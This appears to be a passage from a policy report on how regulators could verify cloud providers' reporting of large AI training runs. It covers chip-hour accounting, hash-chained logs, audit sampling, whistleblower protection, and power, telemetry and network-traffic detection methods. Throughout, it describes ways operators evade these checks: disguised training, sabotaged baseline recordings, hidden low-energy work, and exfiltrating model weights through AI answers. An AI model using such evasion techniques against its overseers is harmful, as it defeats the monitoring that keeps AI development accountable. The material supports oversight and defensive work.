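Officials also need to know when to expect a report. The Treasury could not tell from Amazon's incomplete report in 2015 what Amazon had left out. Providers could therefore file a monthly statement of their total chip-hours and the number of customers above the threshold, even if they had no large runs to report. Officials would then notice a missing statement, and if a provider lied, prosecutors would have a specific false statement to charge.

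### Which check fits which failure

Each of the three financial cases suggests a different check, and a cloud regulator could adapt all of them.

| What went wrong | Check | Version for a cloud provider | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD's software skipped 92% of transactions | Compare all activity with monitored activity | Match every chip-hour to a known user | A user with a false name |
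| Danske's head office relied on what the branch told it | Read the branch's own files | Query usage data at each data centre and subsidiary | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Binance relabelled its US customers | Tamper-evident log | Deposit a daily code calculated from the records | Entries that were false from the start |
| Binance misdescribed its location controls | Planted test accounts | Open accounts with disguised owners | Weaknesses the tests do not cover |
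| Staff at all three firms knew of the problem | Protected whistleblowers | The same | Schemes known only to a few loyal people |

Danske's headquarters in Copenhagen relied on the branch's assurances for years, but auditors from outside the branch found shell companies in its files within days. An auditor of a cloud provider should likewise be able to search the usage database directly, including at foreign subsidiaries, instead of reading a summary prepared by headquarters. The auditor should also see payment records, which might reveal false customer names like those in Microsoft's Russian sales records.

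Test accounts work well for checking identity controls because they are cheap. A prospective partner used one to expose Binance's weak location controls. A regulator could open cloud accounts for shell companies with a concealed foreign owner, or open two accounts with the same payment details and see whether the provider connects them. Testing how a provider reports a training run is harder because a full-size test would cost about $144 million. Officials could instead ask a cooperative developer for its own records of a real run and compare them with what the provider filed.

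### Accounting for every chip-hour

TD could have found its coverage gap years earlier by comparing the number of transactions it processed with the number its software examined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a similar method for data centres, called compute accounting. The operator adds up the declared chip use that an inspector has verified, then compares the total with the chips' capacity over the same period. If little capacity is left over, the operator cannot have carried out a large secret run on those chips.

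Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Chip-hours largely avoid this discrepancy because they measure how long chips were in use, including the time spent on repeated calculations.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips, which offer 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. It can account for 69 million of these as customer use, staff use, maintenance or idle time, but 3 million are missing from its records. At 40% utilisation, a run needs about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations, so hiding such a run in a gap of this size would take 23 months. If the provider had a million chips, the same 4% gap would be 30 million chip-hours a month, enough to hide a reportable run in about ten weeks. Large providers would therefore have to account for a much higher percentage of their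 chip-hours than small ones.

The calculation is worthless if the provider understates how many chips it has. Chip makers' sales records offer an independent figure, and the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for such records when it investigated Megaspeed. But chips break, sit in storage and change hands, and a buyer can order through another company, so inspectors would have to count at least some chips in person. Even an exact count would cover only the data centres inspectors knew about, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden ones as a separate problem.

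### How a tamper-evident log works

When Binance changed US customers' country code to "UNKWN", the old entry disappeared from its current records. A hash-chained log would have exposed the change. A hash function is a calculation that turns a record of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same record always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the record gives a completely different one. In a hash-chained log, the computer calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

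new hash = H(new entry, previous hash)

Every hash depends on all the entries before it. The provider sends the latest hash to the regulator each day. If someone later edits an old entry, the hashes from that point on change, and the last hash no longer matches the regulator's copy.

In a toy version, each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 5, adding the new entry and dividing by 97. The first calculation uses zero as the previous hash. The entries are a customer's daily chip-hours, and someone later changes the second from 300 to 200.

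| Day | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the edit | Hash after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 23 | 120 | 23 |
| 2 | 300 | 27 | 200 | 24 |
| 3 | 80 | 21 | 80 | 6 |

The regulator holds the number 21. When an auditor recalculates the chain and gets 6, the mismatch reveals the edit, even though the third day's entry is unchanged. With this toy function, someone could change 300 to 203 without changing the hash. Real hash functions have so many possible results that nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute entry with the same hash.

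The regulator needs its own copy of the hashes because otherwise the provider could edit an entry and recalculate the whole chain. Even with that copy, the provider can edit an entry before it sends the day's hash, so shorter intervals between hashes are safer. Staff correct an honest mistake by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

A hash chain exposes later edits, but not entries that were false or missing from the beginning. The hashes will still match if an employee records a Chinese customer as Singaporean on the first day, or if nobody records a training run at all. A hash chain would not have exposed the omission in TD's cash reports that left out Sze's name. Nor would it have exposed the gaps in Microsoft's security logs in 2024, because the missing events never reached the central platform where the company could have added them to a chain.

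### How many records to check

Auditors can look for false entries by checking a random sample. If a fraction f of the items on a list is faulty and an auditor checks n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one faulty item = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose 5% of the items are faulty. Each check has a 95% chance of hitting a sound item, so the chance that 31 checks find no faults is 0.95^31, or about 20%. The auditor therefore has about an 80% chance of finding at least one fault with 31 checks, and a 95% chance with 59. The table gives the results for rarer faults.

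| Share of items that are faulty | 31 checks | 59 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 27% | 45% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% | 26% | 96% |
| Faulty items left off the list | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For a long list, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the list's length. The formula assumes that the auditor, not the provider, chooses the items, and that the auditor recognises a fault when checking a faulty item. If the provider has left the faulty items off the list, even thousands of checks will not find them. Binance's reviewers had this problem because they drew 31 accounts from a pool that excluded customers who had given only an email address.

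Ordinary sampling also works poorly for AI training, because a single unreported run may matter more than thousands of small errors. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an unreported developer, 59 random checks have only a 0.6% chance of finding it. An auditor would do better to sample chips. Suppose a provider has a million chips and a secret run uses 30,000 of them for 100 days. If the auditor picks one chip at random every day and finds out who is using it, each check has a 3% chance of finding the run, and 100 days of checks have about a 95% chance.

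Sampling chips also helps detect missing records, because the auditor starts from the equipment in the building rather than the provider's list of jobs. But the auditor still has to find out what each sampled chip is doing without taking the provider's word for it.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Danske's whistleblower wrote to head office, whose executives then cancelled an outside investigation. Employees of a cloud provider would need a way to contact the regulator directly.

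Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods that governments could use without new technology. Hiding a large training run would involve many people, including the engineers who train the model, the staff who manage the chips, suppliers, and finance employees. But a firm could limit knowledge of the run to a small, loyal group, so Baker and colleagues do not know how effective such programmes would be.

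They suggest several protections for whistleblowers. All relevant employees could meet the inspectors for the same length of time, so that a longer meeting would not reveal who the whistleblower is. Amazon's cloud business alone has around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to choose those most likely to know about a violation. A reward could encourage people to come forward, and paying it only after independent confirmation would discourage false claims. The rules could also let employees describe a violation in general terms without handing over models or code.

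### Measuring compute without trusting the provider

Chips draw electricity and exchange data in patterns that depend on what they are doing. Since 2025 researchers have tested whether an outsider could use these patterns to detect training. Most assume the operator is trying to deceive the inspector, as a state might under an international agreement. A regulator concerned only with neglect would need only much simpler tests.

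The simplest source of evidence is telemetry, the measurements chips make of themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used it to recognise training with 98% accuracy on nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43% against the best disguise. A provider could use this method on customers who try to disguise their work. It would also help uncover runs that a developer splits between providers, if each provider can recognise its own part. It is less useful for checking the provider itself, because the provider controls the chips that produce the measurements.

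An outside sensor avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways. For three of the disguises, an improved detector caught at least 99% of the training without prior examples of that disguise.

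*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to detect hidden training without needing examples of it. An inspector first records the current a chip draws during permitted work, such as answering users' questions, and then looks for anything different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator can sabotage it by secretly training during the first recording. Adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work made the detector miss one form of hidden training completely, without causing any false alarms that might have alerted the inspector.

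The inspector can test the detector by openly running some training and checking whether the detector flags it. In one experiment, this test would have exposed a badly calibrated detector, which flagged only 0.17% of the known training. It would not have exposed the sabotage, because the detector still flagged ordinary training and missed only disguised training. Inspectors would therefore need to test disguised training too, much as a regulator would need more than one kind of test account.

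Attaching a sensor to every chip would be a large job, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for training in the power supply of a whole data centre. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings.

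The false-alarm rate was 1% per five-minute recording, which would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre. Combining the recordings over a whole day cut the rate to about 0.1% a day. The most effective disguise found was to vary the amount of work in each training step. It hid 73% of the five-minute recordings but only 13% of runs over a full day, and in a small experiment it required 93% more computing to train an equally good model. These detection rates come from a simulated data centre, and some legitimate work has a rhythm similar to that of training.

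### Why power readings cannot show how much computing took place

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much extra work an operator could hide from someone who knew exactly how much electricity a chip had used. The answer depends on the energy used per operation, which varied about 25-fold on an Nvidia A100 with the number format and the data. An operator can therefore do its declared work with low-energy operations, let the inspector assume that the work took more energy, and use the difference for undeclared work.

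An experiment on real chips demonstrated this. While doing declared work that filled about 22% of its capacity, a chip also did hidden work equal to 41% of its capacity, without using more energy than honest work could have. In theory, an operator could hide at most 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in a simpler number format runs faster than the declared work.

Further checks could lower the limit sharply. It would fall to about 7% if the inspector could repeat the declared work on a trusted chip, knew the original chip's clock speed, and could assume that the hidden work resembled one of the two AI workloads measured in the paper. No deployable method yet lets an inspector learn the clock speed reliably, and the result has been shown only for a single chip, not a whole data centre. Even if it held for a data centre with a million chips, 7% would be 70,000 chips, more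 than twice as many as the example run needs. Power readings could therefore support an account of chip-hours but could not replace it.

### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

An inspector could also monitor a data centre's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that hashes all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector can pick some hashes at random and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector. If the operator cannot produce matching data, or the data does not fit the work the operator declared, the inspector has evidence of a violation.

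This would make it harder to train a model secretly and then move it elsewhere, including to a second provider that would finish the run. But an operator could still hide information in its AI models' answers to users. The paper estimates that, in the worst case, an operator with a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Nobody has yet tested the complete design. The paper expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

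| Method | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip telemetry | 98% accuracy on nine chip types (Rahman and Tajdari) | The provider controls the chips |
| Power draw of one chip | 97% accuracy (Gargiulo and Kulp) | A sensor for every chip |
| Comparison with permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes caught on one chip (Kimpson) | The operator can spoil the first recording |
| Power draw of a data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training (Kimpson and colleagues) | Detection rates come from simulations |
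| Total energy use | Hidden work of up to 41% of capacity shown, 116% possible (Kimpson and colleagues) | Too imprecise alone |
| Hashes of network traffic | Design only (Cankaya and colleagues) | Information hidden in AI answers |

### What checking would cost in money and privacy

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data customers send to an AI model would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Privacy is a harder problem than cost, because the data can include medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep it. The paper suggests storing the data for only a few days, or letting large customers keep their own copies and produce them on request. A regulator that only wanted to know how many chips each customer had used would not need this data.

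The detailed outside sensors that can best recognise training might also expose a developer's trade secrets. In earlier experiments that Kimpson and colleagues cite, observers worked out the design of an AI model from the magnetic field around a chip. A meter that takes a few readings a second for a whole data centre would probably reveal much less.

Hashes could limit what the government sees in ordinary provider records too. Every day, a provider could send the regulator a hash of each customer's compute record and keep the record itself. The regulator would choose some of the hashes at random, and the provider would have to produce the matching records. The provider could not know in advance which records it would have to show, and most customers' details would stay with the provider.
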